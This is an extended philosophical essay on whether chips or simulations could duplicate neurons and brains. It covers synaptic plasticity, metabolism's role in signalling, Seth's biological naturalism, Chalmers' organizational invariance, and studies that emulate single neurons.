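Suppose a synapse starts with a 0.3 probability of releasing transmitter in response to a spike, and that this probability falls by a tenth after each release. After ten releases, it is 0.3 × 0.9¹⁰, or about 0.105. Someone who records only spikes and releases will conclude that the synapse's rule has changed. But if the release probability, p, counts as part of the synapse's state, the same rule applies throughout. When a spike arrives, the synapse releases transmitter with probability p. If it does, p is multiplied by 0.9. Otherwise, p stays the same.

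A copy with a constant release probability of 0.3 matches the synapse only until the first release. On average, the copy needs about 33 spikes to release transmitter ten times, while the original needs 56. After ten releases each, the copy is almost three times as likely as the original to release transmitter at the next spike. A copy that stores p and updates it in the same way as the original keeps matching its probabilities.

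The same method works if the amount by which p falls also changes. For example, the reduction might start at 10% and shrink slightly with each release. The engineer can store the current reduction as a second number and include a rule for updating it. Real synapses also recover with time, so the copy would need to track time too. The engineer can keep adding quantities and update rules as needed, provided that the process ends with a finite number of quantities whose update rules are fixed.

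Cao comes close to this idea when discussing the thought experiment in which chips replace neurons one by one. She suggests that a neuron's "output" should include changes in its own state, because these affect how it responds later. A chip would then fail to match a neuron if it produced the right spikes but didn't change internally as the neuron would. Cao also considers whether plasticity is secondary and can be ignored when someone is merely perceiving or acting at an instant. She allows that this may be reasonable for comparisons over hundreds of milliseconds, but adds that self-modification may matter even over shorter periods, for example in adaptation or in keeping the system stable.

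A short comparison can miss a change that builds up slowly. If each spike lengthened a neuron's delay by four microseconds, ten pulses a second would add only about 12 microseconds in 300 milliseconds, but about 2.4 milliseconds in a minute. A copy with a constant delay could easily pass a 300-millisecond test and fail a one-minute test.

Gal and Marom's own model shows how fixed equations can produce the changing behaviour of a real neuron. The model has one quantity, γ, for recent activity and another, x, for the availability of ion channels that oppose spikes. The basic equation is:

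dx/dt = (γ − 1)x − x²

x falls to zero when γ is held below 1 and settles at γ − 1 when γ is held above 1. The model neuron responds to a pulse only when x is zero. Each spike raises γ slightly, and γ slowly falls while the neuron is silent, so frequent spikes push the neuron towards silence, and silence lets it recover. In simulations, the model had a critical pulse rate and produced short runs of spikes and occasional very long silences, much like the real neurons. But it did not reproduce the gradual adjustment of the delay when the pulse rate changed, and Gal and Marom write that its microscopic details are probably wrong.

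The choice of extra variables matters because a copy can have a memory of its past and still behave wrongly. *Slow dynamics of neuronal excitability under pulse stimulation* (2011) analyses common neuron models that already include slowly changing quantities. Under regular pulses, the models settle into a stable pattern that repeats exactly, whereas real neurons remain irregular over many timescales.

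A few variables are sometimes enough to describe how neural responses change. *Slow dynamics in features of synchronized neural network responses* describes cultured cortical networks that responded to repeated stimulation with bursts of spikes. Changes in the response over several minutes could be described by two measurable quantities, the time a burst took to reach its peak and the time it took to die away. Even the long memory of single neurons might not need many variables. Modellers can approximate a power law by adding together several traces of past activity that fade at different speeds. With one trace for each tenfold increase in duration, about six would cover the range from a tenth of a second to a day, and about 11 would cover a century. A very long memory therefore doesn't always require a very large state, although these traces would not be enough if the neuron also remembered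 particular sequences of spikes.

The reply becomes trivial if a system's entire past counts as part of its present state. Every system then has a fixed rule, because the rule can list what the system does after each possible past. This would be true of a brain whatever neuroscientists discovered about it, so it doesn't show that anyone could build a copy. For the reply to be useful, the extra variables have to correspond to something physical in the neuron, such as how many of its ion channels are available, and the copy has to contain something that changes in the same way.

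Bishop and Nasuto (2026) argue in *From Maps to Metabolism*, as a more general objection to computational descriptions, that the physical facts don't determine how to divide a system into states. Even so, redefining the state to include the release probability doesn't guarantee that the rule stays fixed. We choose whether to include the probability, but once we have, whether it falls by a tenth after each release depends on the synapse. If it sometimes fell by a tenth and sometimes by half from the same recorded state, we would have to add another variable or assign probabilities to the two reductions. The same test applies to the copy.

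The enlarged state answers the claim that no fixed program could reproduce a system with changing rules. It is less effective against Godfrey-Smith's comparison between brains and the devices people usually propose as duplicates. A living neuron changes in every way its chemistry causes, including ways nobody has discovered. Apart from small hardware changes unrelated to how neurons change, a programmed copy makes only the changes its engineer included. The engineer would have to discover all the slow variables that matter, how they affect one another and how each responds to activity.

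### The objection that computers only follow rules

An older objection to artificial intelligence is that computers always follow rules and so can't be creative or flexible. In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers calls this in many ways the weakest argument that computers could never behave as people do, partly because it is so vague. He replies that the brain may be quite mechanical at the level of neurons, yet people are still flexible. He thinks the objection gets some of its appeal from a narrow idea of computation, in which a computer can only draw conclusions rigidly from stated premises. A simulation of neurons is also a computation, but its rules describe what each neuron does rather than how a person reasons.

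Godfrey-Smith, by contrast, denies that the rules stay the same even at the level of neurons. Chalmers anticipates that an opponent might reject his assumption about neurons, and he can make the same reply about a lower level. A neuron's changing behaviour could result from fixed rules for its ion channels and other molecules, just as a person's flexible behaviour could result from fixed rules for neurons. For example, training an artificial neural network changes the strengths of its connections, so it responds differently to the same input, but the procedure that adjusts the connections can stay the same.

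This reply shows that a system can have fixed rules at one level and changing rules at another, but not how far down the fixed rules are in a brain. If they exist only at the level of molecules, a chip that reproduces a neuron's present responses won't be enough, and the copy has to include much of what happens inside the cell.

### Parts that nobody listed in advance

The synapse example assumes that we know which variables to store. A stronger objection is that organisms make new parts and new kinds of interaction, so nobody could list all their possible states beforehand. Neurons grow new synapses, for example, and a fixed list of synapses would leave them out. A defender of duplicates could list every possible connection in advance and mark most of them "absent". For 1,000 neurons with at most one synapse in each direction between any two, the list would have 999,000 entries. A more practical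 program would start with the existing synapses and add an entry whenever a new one grew. Programs routinely add entries this way, and the rule for adding them can stay fixed while the number of entries changes.

The set of possible new molecules can be easy to describe even when it is too large to list. A protein is a chain of units called amino acids, which come in 20 standard kinds, so a chain of 100 can have 20¹⁰⁰ (about 10¹³⁰) different sequences. Nobody could write them all down, but "every chain of 100 standard amino acids" defines the whole set. A simulation needs to represent only the proteins present at a given moment. It also needs a way to work out what each new protein does, which a list of possible sequences doesn't provide.

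Chalmers argues that because the brain has a finite number of relevant parts, each with a finite number of relevant states, a computational description can capture its relevant causal structure. If he is right, new synapses and proteins only move the brain to another part of a huge but finite space of possibilities. He doesn't need to list the possibilities, but he does assume that the relevant parts and states are finite in number and that their rules are fixed. Someone who thinks organisms create entirely new variables will reject that assumption.

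The theoretical biologist Robert Rosen developed a more radical argument, most fully in *Life Itself* (1991). He used the old philosophical term "efficient cause" for whatever makes a process happen, such as the enzyme that drives a chemical reaction in a cell. Rosen held that organisms are closed to efficient causation, meaning that they produce all the efficient causes they need. If an enzyme f turns food into other materials, something else, Φ, must use those materials to replace f when it breaks down. Φ also needs replacing, and if another enzyme did this, that enzyme would need replacing too. In Rosen's scheme, the organism avoids an endless series because its own products also replace Φ. He concluded that no machine could fully simulate a system with this circular organization.

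A simple circular system is easy to simulate, however. Suppose that enzyme A helps to make B, B helps to make C, and C helps to make A. At each step, 10% of each enzyme breaks down, and each enzyme produces an amount of the next one equal to 10% of its own. If there are 120 units of A and 90 each of B and C, there will be 117, 93 and 90 units after one step, and all three amounts will eventually approach 100. Although the enzymes depend on each other in a circle, an ordinary program can calculate each step from the previous one, so it never needs a result that it hasn't yet calculated.

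Rosen's argument concerned the logical form of the circle, which this example leaves out. In *A computable expression of closure to efficient causation* (2009), Matteo Mossio, Giuseppe Longo and John Stewart addressed the argument by writing Rosen's closure in the lambda calculus, a mathematical system that can express any calculation a computer can do. A function in the lambda calculus can take another function, or even itself, as input, so equations that define functions in terms of one another can have solutions. They concluded that closure could in principle be simulated. They added that closure might not capture everything important about living things, and that a fuller definition of life could still cause problems for computation.

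Longo has himself defended one such possibility. In *No entailing laws, but enablement in the evolution of the biosphere* (2012), Longo, Maël Montévil and Stuart Kauffman argued that nobody can state in advance all the functions that evolution might produce. One of their examples is the swim bladder, the gas-filled organ that many fish use to control their buoyancy. Once it existed, other organisms could live in it. A biologist listing the relevant variables before swim bladders evolved would have had no reason to include this habitat.

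Their argument is about evolution over millions of years, and it isn't clear that it applies to one brain during one lifetime. It also seems to depend on the level of detail. "A place to live inside a swim bladder" is a new variable in a description of organisms and their environments, but the molecules in the bladder obey the same physical laws as before. A molecular simulation wouldn't need a separate entry for each new function, because the functions would result from what the molecules did. Similarly, if a brain developed a new kind of interaction between neurons, a copy with a fixed list of interactions would miss it, but a sufficiently detailed molecular copy would not. The difficulty would then be computing power. Cao points out that simulating a single interaction between two proteins for less than a millisecond already takes an enormous amount of it.

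Followers of Rosen could still object that a simulated enzyme doesn't make anything. In the example above, a computer changes the numbers for A, B and C, but none of those numbers helps to build or repair the computer. A living cell has to make real enzymes or it will die. This objection matters if the organization that a copy must share with a brain includes the way living cells produce and maintain their own parts, but it doesn't affect whether a program can represent the cell's changing states.

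## Deciding what metabolism contributes

A simulated enzyme produces no real molecules, but this is a defect in a copy only if producing them is part of what a brain has to do. Metabolism could supply the energy that signalling uses. It could also provide signals, because some molecules involved in energy and upkeep change how neurons respond. Or self-maintenance, in which cells rebuild their parts and keep their boundaries intact, could itself be part of the organization that a copy must share.

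If metabolism only supplies power, a copy can use a battery or a mains cable instead. If it also supplies signals, the copy needs quantities that rise and fall as the levels of the signalling molecules do. If self-maintenance counts in its own right, the copy has to keep itself in existence. Metabolism certainly supplies power, and there is good evidence that it supplies signals, so most of the disagreement is about self-maintenance.

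### Power and precision

The brain makes up about 2% of a person's weight but uses about 20% of the body's energy at rest. Much of this energy powers pumps that push ions back across a neuron's membrane after it signals. The pumps run on ATP (adenosine triphosphate), a small molecule that releases energy when it loses one of its three phosphate groups. If metabolism did nothing except recharge ATP, an engineer could power the copy with electricity instead without changing how it processed signals, just as a lamp can give the same light on battery or mains power.

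The philosopher Paul Thagard thinks this understates the role of energy. In *Energy Requirements Undermine Substrate Independence and Mind-Body Functionalism* (2022), he argues that information processing can't be independent of the material that does it, because all real information processing depends on energy, and energy depends on materials. He uses this to argue against claims that people could transfer their minds into computers or might already be living in a simulation.

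Thagard's premises are true, but they show only that a mind needs some suitable material. A bridge needs a material strong enough to hold it up, but engineers can still choose between steel and stone. To exclude silicon, one would have to show that a silicon copy needs more energy than it could get. A copy that used a million times the brain's 20 watts would need 20 megawatts, which a small power station can supply. A copy that used 10¹⁵ times as much as the brain would need about a thousand times the power that all of humanity now uses. We can't tell from his general argument which figure is closer to the truth, and the answer depends heavily on how much detail the copy has to include.

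The brain's energy supply can also affect its signals. Padamsey and colleagues (2022) recorded from the visual cortex of food-restricted mice and found that the synapses used 29% less ATP than those of well-fed mice, because smaller currents flowed into the receiving neurons. The neurons compensated by raising their electrical resistance, so that a given current changed their voltage more, and by moving their resting voltage closer to the firing threshold. They fired at about the same rate as before but became less selective. Many neurons in this area respond best to edges at a particular angle, and the range of angles they responded to became 32% wider. The food-restricted mice were also worse at telling similar patterns apart.

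Precision returned when the researchers gave the mice leptin, a hormone released by fat tissue. This suggests that the neurons were responding to a signal that the body's reserves were low, and had not simply run short of fuel.

A copy running on mains power would have the eyesight of someone who was always well fed. That would be harmless, or even an improvement, if the copy only had to see. But if it had to respond as a particular person would in any condition, it would need to represent leptin and its effects on currents, resistance and tuning.

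### Molecules that carry both energy and signals

Leptin comes from outside the brain, but Cao argues that metabolism and information processing are also entangled inside it. ATP is an example. ATP released by neurons or glial cells acts as a signal, because neurons have receptors for it. Enzymes outside the cells then strip off its phosphate groups and leave adenosine, which attaches to other receptors and often makes neurons release less transmitter. Caffeine keeps people awake largely by blocking these adenosine receptors. Adenosine builds up when cells use a lot of energy, so it can quieten neurons that have been very active. A similar molecule won't necessarily work as a substitute. Cao points out that neurons also have receptors for guanosine, whose effects overlap only partly with those of adenosine.

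In a simple model, a synapse releases transmitter with probability 0.3 / (1 + a), where a is the local level of adenosine. Each spike adds 0.01 to a, and 2% of the adenosine disappears every second. At one spike a second, a settles at about 0.5 and the release probability at 0.2. At ten spikes a second, a settles at about 5 and the probability at 0.05. An engineer who measured the synapse only at the slower rate, and left out adenosine, would build a copy that released transmitter four times as often as the original at the faster rate. Including a in the copy's state would correct this without the copy having to break down any ATP.

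Nitric oxide is harder to copy. It is a gas that passes through cell membranes, so it can spread without synapses. Godfrey-Smith uses it to illustrate that the brain's information processing is not sharply separate from its metabolism. Nitric oxide moves between neurons, glial cells and blood vessels, and it affects plasticity and the distribution of neurotransmitter receptors. The same molecule also widens blood vessels, which brings more oxygen and glucose to neurons.

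The neuroscientist Anil Seth, in *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism* (2025), takes up Cao's discussion of nitric oxide and argues that a silicon replacement would have to detect the gas, or a simulated version of it, at an infeasible number of places. If the gas from one source remained effective for 10 micrometres in every direction, it would reach about 4,200 cubic micrometres of tissue, or about 4,000 synapses at roughly one synapse per cubic micrometre of cortex. This is a serious difficulty for replacing neurons one at a time in a living brain, because the chips would have to sense and release a real gas.

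A simulation of the whole brain could instead divide it into small cubes and store the concentration of nitric oxide in each. If the cubes were one micrometre wide, there would be about 10¹⁵ of them. A simple method would have to update each one about 18,000 times a second to track the gas's spread, or about 2 × 10¹⁹ updates a second for just one type of molecule. Cubes ten times wider would reduce this by a factor of 100,000, but they would be too coarse if the gas acts mainly within a micrometre or two of its source. Seth's objection is therefore much stronger against gradual replacement than against simulation, where the main difficulty is the amount of computation.

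Astrocytes, a star-shaped type of glial cell, also combine upkeep with signalling. They help supply neurons with fuel and clear away used transmitter, and they release ATP and other signalling molecules that act on synapses. Cao cites suggestive results from slices of hippocampus in which astrocytes released glutamate, the brain's main excitatory transmitter, which influenced neurons and apparently synchronized their activity. She also cites experiments on fruit flies in which astrocytes directly controlled startle responses and movement towards or away from chemicals. A copy that replaced astrocytes with something that only supplied fuel would lose these effects.

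Some spikes may be part of a neuron's upkeep. Chintaluri and Vogels (2023), cited by Seth, proposed that neurons fire some spikes to prevent a build-up of reactive oxygen species, which are harmful by-products of making ATP. They supported the idea with models, so it is still a hypothesis about real neurons. A chip wouldn't need this protection, but other neurons receive these spikes along with the rest, so leaving them out would change what happened elsewhere in the brain. To avoid that, the engineer would have to make the chip fire when a real neuron's metabolism would have triggered a spike.

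### Why parts with several jobs are hard to replace

Cao's main argument, which doesn't depend on any one of these molecules, is that function constrains material, and does so much more tightly when one part has several functions. A mousetrap has a single job, so many designs and materials will do. But as organisms evolve, existing parts take on new jobs, and other parts come to depend on them. The philosopher William Wimsatt called this generative entrenchment. Anything that replaces an entrenched part has to do all of its jobs. If one material in ten could do each of three jobs, and the jobs made independent demands, only one material in a thousand could do all three. Cao concludes that Putnam's bet on multiple realizability was much less favourable than it seemed.

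She applies this to the full range of states and processes of ordinary mental life. For very specific capacities, tested under restricted conditions, she is agnostic or even optimistic about other materials, because far fewer functional properties matter.

An engineer could avoid the problem by dividing ATP's jobs among several parts. For example, a battery could supply the energy that ATP supplies in a neuron, and a number in memory could represent ATP's effects as a signal. The copy would then have two components where the neuron has one kind of molecule, so the copy and the neuron would be organized differently at the molecular level. They could still be organized the same way under a coarser description that included only how activity affects transmitter release. Cao's argument is therefore strongest if the copy has to match the brain in very fine detail.

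In another reply, from 2009, Aizawa and Carl Gillett argued that a difference in one property can compensate for a difference in another. Padamsey's hungry mice are a natural example. If the current into a neuron falls by a fifth and the neuron's resistance rises by a quarter, the change in voltage stays the same (0.8 × 1.25 = 1). But the compensation in the mice preserved only the firing rate, not the sharpness of tuning. An engineer who relies on compensation therefore has to check every effect that matters, and Cao has given good reasons to expect many of them.

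But even a long list would contain only signals. A copy that reproduced every effect of adenosine, nitric oxide and astrocytes on the brain's activity would fill the signalling role completely, even if no part of it took in food, produced energy or repaired itself.

### Self-maintenance as part of what a brain does

Godfrey-Smith would still find something missing, because he thinks a living system's information processing is integrated with the activity of keeping itself going. He develops the idea from very simple organisms. The bacterium *E. coli* compares the present level of a chemical with the level a few seconds earlier. It swims straight on if conditions are improving and tumbles at random if they are getting worse. A short program could follow the same rule, but the bacterium uses it to reach conditions in which it can survive, and it also controls what crosses its boundary. Godfrey-Smith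 calls such activity proto-cognitive. He thinks it gives the cell a point of view in a richer sense than a digital camera has, although the camera also senses and computes.

He is cautious about how closely metabolism and cognition are connected in general. All the bacteria whose genomes he knew of had some genes for adjusting their metabolism to outside conditions, but he allows that an organism in an easy enough environment might manage without this ability. He also doesn't claim that metabolism is enough for experience, which in his view requires richer forms of sensing and action. He claims that metabolism and information processing are tightly connected in organisms like us, even if they could be separated in principle.

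The usual artificial systems process a lot of information but have no metabolism. Unlike the philosopher John Searle, who held that computers merely simulate sensing and inference, Godfrey-Smith accepts that such systems may really do both. But he argues that they can share only coarse-grained functional properties with living systems. The finer properties include many small computations inside each cell, signal-like interactions between cells, self-maintenance and boundary control. If these belong to the organization that matters, a duplicate has to include living activity.

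Godfrey-Smith doubts that living activity could arise in just any form, though he doesn't insist on particular chemical elements. He follows Hoffmann, who thinks devices could work completely autonomously only at the scale of the molecular storm inside cells, where energy changes easily between chemical, electrical and mechanical forms. Godfrey-Smith thinks people might eventually build self-maintaining systems that handle energy differently, but expects this to require a different approach from familiar work in AI and robotics.

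The weak point in this argument is the step from integration to relevance. A ship's crew both steers and repairs it, and a repair sometimes forces a change of course. Someone could still describe the steering completely by recording when repairs affected it, without describing the carpentry. Similarly, a copy might need to include nothing about metabolism except its effects on signalling. Godfrey-Smith says the finer properties matter in ways we can independently recognize as important to cognition, and gives plasticity as his example. But a copy can include plasticity by storing more variables. The example shows that a coarse copy would leave out something important, but it doesn't settle whether the copy must also maintain itself.

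Godfrey-Smith tried to make sense of how physical processes give rise to life, how life gives rise to simple forms of cognition, and how cognition in a metabolizing system gives rise to experience. In *Can we make sense of subjective experience in metabolically situated cognitive processes?*, Rosenberg (2018) argues that Godfrey-Smith fails at all three, largely because of the nature of metabolism and its modularization.

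Metabolism would be easier to replace if neurons were modular, meaning that their parts worked fairly independently and affected each other through a limited number of connections. Neurons and liver cells break down glucose through much the same series of reactions. If the rest of the neuron depended only on the ATP produced, an engineer could replace the whole series with another source of energy. The separation isn't complete, however, because adenosine and nitric oxide carry effects between metabolism and signalling. An engineer could manage a few such connections but perhaps not thousands, so the dispute is partly about the biological question of how many there are.

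### Seth's biological naturalism

Seth offers a reason to think that upkeep matters to consciousness in particular. He defends biological naturalism, the view that only living systems are conscious, though not necessarily all of them. He begins with predictive processing, a group of theories in which the brain perceives by predicting its sensory signals and correcting its errors. Seth extends this to signals from inside the body, where prediction mainly serves to keep quantities such as blood pressure within safe limits. He thinks emotions are how this regulation feels. Single cells also regulate themselves, so he finds no level at which the work of staying alive stops and a separate system for processing information begins.

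Seth applies the idea of autopoiesis, or self-production, to cells. An autopoietic system continually makes its own components and maintains a boundary between itself and its surroundings. A cell does this, whereas a car factory makes cars and a computer makes outputs. In Seth's view, what an autopoietic system does can't be separated from what it is.

The free energy principle is supposed to connect cells with perception. Suppose p(s) is the probability of a sensory state s, according to a system's model of the world. The surprise of that state is −ln p(s), so a state with a probability of 0.5 has a surprise of about 0.7, and one with a probability of 0.01 has a surprise of about 4.6. The system can't measure its surprise directly, but it can reduce a quantity called variational free energy, F:

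F = −ln p(s) + D

D measures how far the system's beliefs about the causes of its sensations are from the best beliefs it could have, given its model. D is never negative, so F is never less than the surprise. According to the principle, living systems survive by keeping F low, which keeps them in the states they expect to be in. Seth suggests that reducing F may in some physical sense be the same process as reducing the free energy of chemistry, which metabolism does. If so, an engineer couldn't remove metabolism without changing perception. But two quantities can have similar equations without being the same thing, and Seth acknowledges that the meaning of this equivalence is disputed, as are the larger claims made for the principle.

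Seth distinguishes weaker and stronger forms of the view. In a weaker form, consciousness depends on functions that only living systems can carry out, such as processes with very precise timing, although one could describe them without mentioning a material. In a stronger form, which he favours, the functions may include their material by definition, as digestion requires real food. He adds that a sufficiently fine description might turn these material properties into functional ones. He doesn't require life to be based on carbon, and he says his case isn't watertight.

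In *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, a commentary on Seth's article, Godfrey-Smith (2025) welcomes biological naturalism but rejects this route to it. He objects that action doesn't exist to make sensations predictable. A male funnel-web spider can stay in his den for years and catch passing prey. Leaving would expose him to many surprises, but he has to leave to mate. Seth has answered similar objections by saying that organisms must let some things change so that others can stay the same. Godfrey-Smith replies that reproduction isn't a matter of keeping anything the same. Corals release their eggs and sperm into the sea and never find out whether they timed it well, so better timing can't make their later sensations more predictable.

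These examples count against the claim that all behaviour serves prediction. Godfrey-Smith thinks perception in complex animals may still work by prediction, and the examples don't affect that narrower claim. But without the broader claim, Seth's link between perception and the upkeep of single cells is much weaker.

In another commentary, *Defining Biological Naturalism*, Johannes Kleiner raises a problem with the properties that Seth selects. Engineers already use predictive processing and the free energy principle to design AI systems, and they are building hardware with continuous dynamics and precise timing. Kleiner suspects that they could add self-maintenance if it proves useful. A biological naturalist who names a definite property may therefore have to accept that some future machine has it. If they instead keep changing the property to one that machines still lack, their view is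 defined only by the current limits of machines.

Kleiner suggests escaping this dilemma by defining biological naturalism as the claim that no single formal description captures what makes organisms capable of pain and other experiences. A specification for building a machine is a formal description, so no machine could be conscious simply because it met its specification. This rules out artificial duplicates, but does so by no longer trying to find which property of life is responsible. A biological naturalist who thinks self-maintenance is that property would do better to accept that a self-maintaining machine might be conscious.

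Seth could accept this too, since he says that conscious AI would have to be living AI in some relevant sense. But it is then hard to decide what counts as living. In a report for the research organisation Rethink Priorities, Christian de Weerd observes that an artificial system might have a metabolism, or even be autopoietic, without clearly being alive. *Diverse Intelligence*, a preprint written in response to Seth, uses hybrids of evolved and engineered materials to argue that we are very unlikely to find convincing limits on what could be conscious. Such hybrids make the boundary of life less clear, but they provide little support for the claim that an ordinary computer could be conscious, because any consciousness in a hybrid may depend on its living part.

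The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel makes a more basic complaint in *Two Flavors of Biological Naturalism* (2026), that it is unclear exactly which property of animals computers lack and why that property should matter. Self-maintenance is a reasonable answer to the first question. On the second, Seth mainly argues that if features of being alive explained features of experience, such as why emotions feel good or bad, a necessary connection between life and consciousness would become more plausible. This is still a research programme, and a successful explanation of human emotion wouldn't show that every conscious system must have emotions for the same reason.

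### What a simulated metabolism leaves out

A natural reply to all these arguments is that a computer can simulate metabolism too. Seth answers that a simulation generally lacks the powers of what it simulates. Simulating rain doesn't make a computer wet, and simulating digestion doesn't break down food.

Chalmers accepts that simulating rain or digestion doesn't reproduce it. In *A Computational Foundation for the Study of Cognition*, he calls a property an organizational invariant if it survives every change that preserves a system's pattern of causes and effects. Having a feedback loop is an organizational invariant, since anything with the same causal pattern has the loop. Digestion isn't, because if someone gradually replaced the parts of a stomach with pieces of metal that affected each other in the same pattern, it would eventually stop breaking down food. Wetness isn't either, because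 it depends on a liquid. A sufficiently detailed simulation of a system reproduces its organizational invariants but may not reproduce its other properties.

A participant in the forum discussion *contra anil seth on ai consciousness* makes the same distinction by contrasting a simulated hurricane, which doesn't wet anyone, with a simulated calculator, which does add and multiply. Seth agrees that simulating a computation can be enough to carry it out, and he thinks a good enough simulation of intelligence might count as intelligence. He denies that we can assume the same about consciousness. The examples of rain and calculators can't settle this, because each side chooses the one that resembles its own view of the mind. Saying that simulated rain would feel wet to a simulated person doesn't help either, because, as Seth points out, it assumes that the simulated person feels something.

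Alexander Lerchner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, goes further than Seth in *The Abstraction Fallacy* (2026). He argues that computation isn't a physical process in its own right. A computer contains continuously varying voltages, and these become symbols only when someone who already has experiences sorts them into a finite set of meaningful states. He concludes that a program can't produce experience, because it needs an experiencing being to count as a program. He allows that an artificial system might be conscious because of its physical make-up, but not because of the program it runs.

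Chalmers' answer to Putnam's argument about the rock also applies to Lerchner's argument. We choose which voltages to call 0 and 1, but not whether they cause the right later voltages for every possible input. Unlike a rock, a computer running a simulation has that causal structure, even if nobody interprets it. Lerchner can reply that the structure belongs to the voltages and not to the symbols. A defender of organizational invariance can accept this, because the principle concerns causal structure and doesn't require the symbols to mean anything. That leaves Lerchner's claim that causal structure is not enough for experience, which doesn't follow from the fact that people choose how to label voltages. His argument also gives metabolism no special role.

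Self-maintenance is harder to classify than rain or addition. It includes a pattern of dependence between processes, which a simulation can reproduce, as with the three enzymes that help to make one another. But it also includes making the parts that carry out those processes, which an ordinary simulation doesn't reproduce. The computer keeps running when the simulated cell's membrane bursts and the cell dies, and it stops when someone unplugs it, even if its last stored numbers describe a healthy cell.

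Chalmers' format for describing organization makes this difference easy to miss, because an enzyme that has broken down can appear in it simply as "absent". A cell losing an enzyme can then be the same kind of change as a computer setting a number to zero. People who think only the pattern of dependence matters can accept this as a harmless simplification, while those who think the making of parts matters in its own right will say the format leaves out what makes a cell different. On the second view, simulation alone doesn't provide self-maintenance, just as it doesn't provide digestion or wetness.

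This would exclude simulations on ordinary computers without excluding every artificial duplicate. A machine that gathered materials, rebuilt its own circuits and broke down when it stopped doing so would really maintain itself. Seth thinks a robot could have real needs for energy and physical integrity, and so a non-biological way of keeping itself stable. He doesn't regard this as autopoiesis, because the robot wouldn't produce its own components. A machine that did would be much closer to what he and Godfrey-Smith have in mind, even if it contained no carbon.

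Anyone who makes self-maintenance a requirement also has to specify how much of its own maintenance a system must do. A patient on dialysis relies on a machine to filter their blood, and nobody thinks this makes them less conscious. Neurons depend on glial cells, and the brain depends on the heart and lungs. A supporter of the requirement could reply that it applies to individual cells, and that the patient's neurons still rebuild their own proteins and membranes. In that case, a chip that technicians had to replace every few years would fail to duplicate a neuron even if it always sent and received the right signals.

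## Comparing whole histories instead of single operations

Godfrey-Smith objects that Chalmers' argument from noise considers one response at a time, while the effects of noise and changing rules "accumulate and compound" over many responses. He thinks noise gives the copy something more to match, rather than lowering the standard for a duplicate.

Differences can build up over time, as one altered response leads to another, and also as engineers replace more of a brain's cells. In *Simulation Scenarios and Philosophy*, Godfrey-Smith (2023) writes that early in a gradual replacement, an action might take a millisecond longer or a hand might move a millimetre further, and that the differences would grow as the replacement continued. He disagrees with the assumption, made in the thought experiment with chips, that behaviour would stay exactly the same throughout.

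A brain changes with experience whether or not anyone replaces its cells. So, as Godfrey-Smith points out, anyone who says that slowly replacing neurons with chips leaves a person unchanged is comparing two histories, one with the replacement and one without, and claiming that nothing else differs between them. He expects that something else would differ.

### How a brain stores a chance event

Plasticity can make the effects of a random event in a synapse last. If releasing transmitter strengthens a synapse, a chance release makes later releases more likely, and these strengthen the synapse further. The first release would matter little if the brain returned to its earlier state afterwards.

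Suppose a synapse's release probability is (r + 1)/(s + 2), where s is the number of spikes that have reached it and r is the number that triggered a release. The probability starts at 1/2. It rises to 2/3 if the first spike triggers a release and falls to 1/3 if it doesn't. Real synapses follow more complicated rules, but this one shows how much can depend on a few early events. After ten spikes, every number of releases from 0 to 10 is equally likely. After thousands of spikes, the release probability hardly changes, but it may have settled anywhere between 0 and 1. If two such synapses started out identical and received the same spikes, their final probabilities would differ by 1/3 on average.

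Now suppose that an engineer builds a copy with a constant release probability of 1/2. Averaged over all its possible histories, the original also has a probability of 1/2 of releasing transmitter at every spike. But the original has a 1 in 11 chance of releasing transmitter at all of the first ten spikes, while the copy has only a 1 in 1,024 chance. Comparing the spikes one at a time would miss this difference, because it arises from how the original's response to each spike depends on its earlier responses.

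The mismatch is easy to find if the comparison includes changes inside the synapse as well as its output. After one release, the original's release probability is 2/3 and the copy's is still 1/2. Suppose instead that, for every state and input, a copy has the same probability as the original of producing each combination of output and next state. The two systems then have the same probability of producing any given history, because the probability of a history is the product of the probabilities of its steps. For example, the original synapse and a copy that updates its release probability in the same way both have a probability of 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4, or 1/12, of releasing transmitter twice and then failing.

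Comparing single operations is therefore enough in principle, provided that the recorded state includes everything that affects later responses. This applies the reply of enlarging the state to histories, and it works for a copy that follows the brain's complete state, which is what Chalmers describes. But nobody can test a neuron from every state, and a real copy would match each step only approximately.

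The effects of a chance event can also spread to other cells. Godfrey-Smith favours a view based on the work of Bruno van Swinderen, who studies fly brains. In this view, slow electrical oscillations across large parts of the brain make spikes more or less likely, and the spikes in turn affect the oscillations. If a neuron fires slightly later, it contributes to the activity of a different group of cells, so a small delay could do more than make later activity slightly late. Godfrey-Smith says he would bet on this view, but accepts that the details may be wrong.

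### What researchers have copied, and for how long

Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, trained an artificial neural network to reproduce the behaviour of a detailed simulation of a large neuron from the rat cortex. The simulation and the network received the same random input spikes, equivalent to 8,000 excitatory synapses active once a second and 2,000 inhibitory synapses active four times a second. The network estimated the voltage in the cell body and the probability of a spike for every millisecond.

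A network with seven layers predicted both the voltage and the spikes of the simulated neuron well. It accounted for 94.6% of the variance in the voltage. Given a random millisecond with a spike and a random one without, it would assign a higher spike probability to the one with the spike 99.1% of the time. But the neuron fired only about once a second, so even a low error rate produces many false spikes relative to real ones. The researchers chose a threshold at which the network wrongly predicted a spike in 0.2% of the silent milliseconds, or about two false spikes for each real one. Some of these may have been real spikes predicted slightly too early or too late. Beniaguev and colleagues point out that a perfect prediction shifted by one millisecond would count as entirely wrong.

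The result supports Chalmers in one respect, because a system with a very different internal design reproduced most of a complicated neuron model's response to its input. It also ran several orders of magnitude faster than the original simulation. But the network used only a fixed window of recent input, so earlier input could not affect its response. Each simulated run lasted six seconds, and the network's weights did not change after training. The researchers suggest that learning could occur in the layer that represents the synapses while the deeper layers stayed fixed. Such a copy could include some plasticity, but not the slow changes in excitability that experimenters have found in the neurons themselves.

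In *Optimal solid state neurons*, Abu-Hassan, Taylor and colleagues (2019) designed an analogue silicon circuit whose components imitate ion channels. They fitted the circuit's equations to living neurons from the rat's hippocampus and from the part of the brain stem that controls breathing. In one test, they injected a varying current into the cell body of a hippocampal neuron and adjusted the equations to match 0.94 seconds of its voltage. They then used the equations to predict the next 1.96 seconds from the injected current alone.

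The predicted and recorded voltages agreed by 94% to 97% across 60 patterns of current. The spikes matched less well. On a scale where 0% means that spikes coincide only as often as expected by chance and 100% means that they all coincide, two examples from the hippocampal neuron scored 29% and 43%, and two from the breathing neuron scored 71% and 56%.

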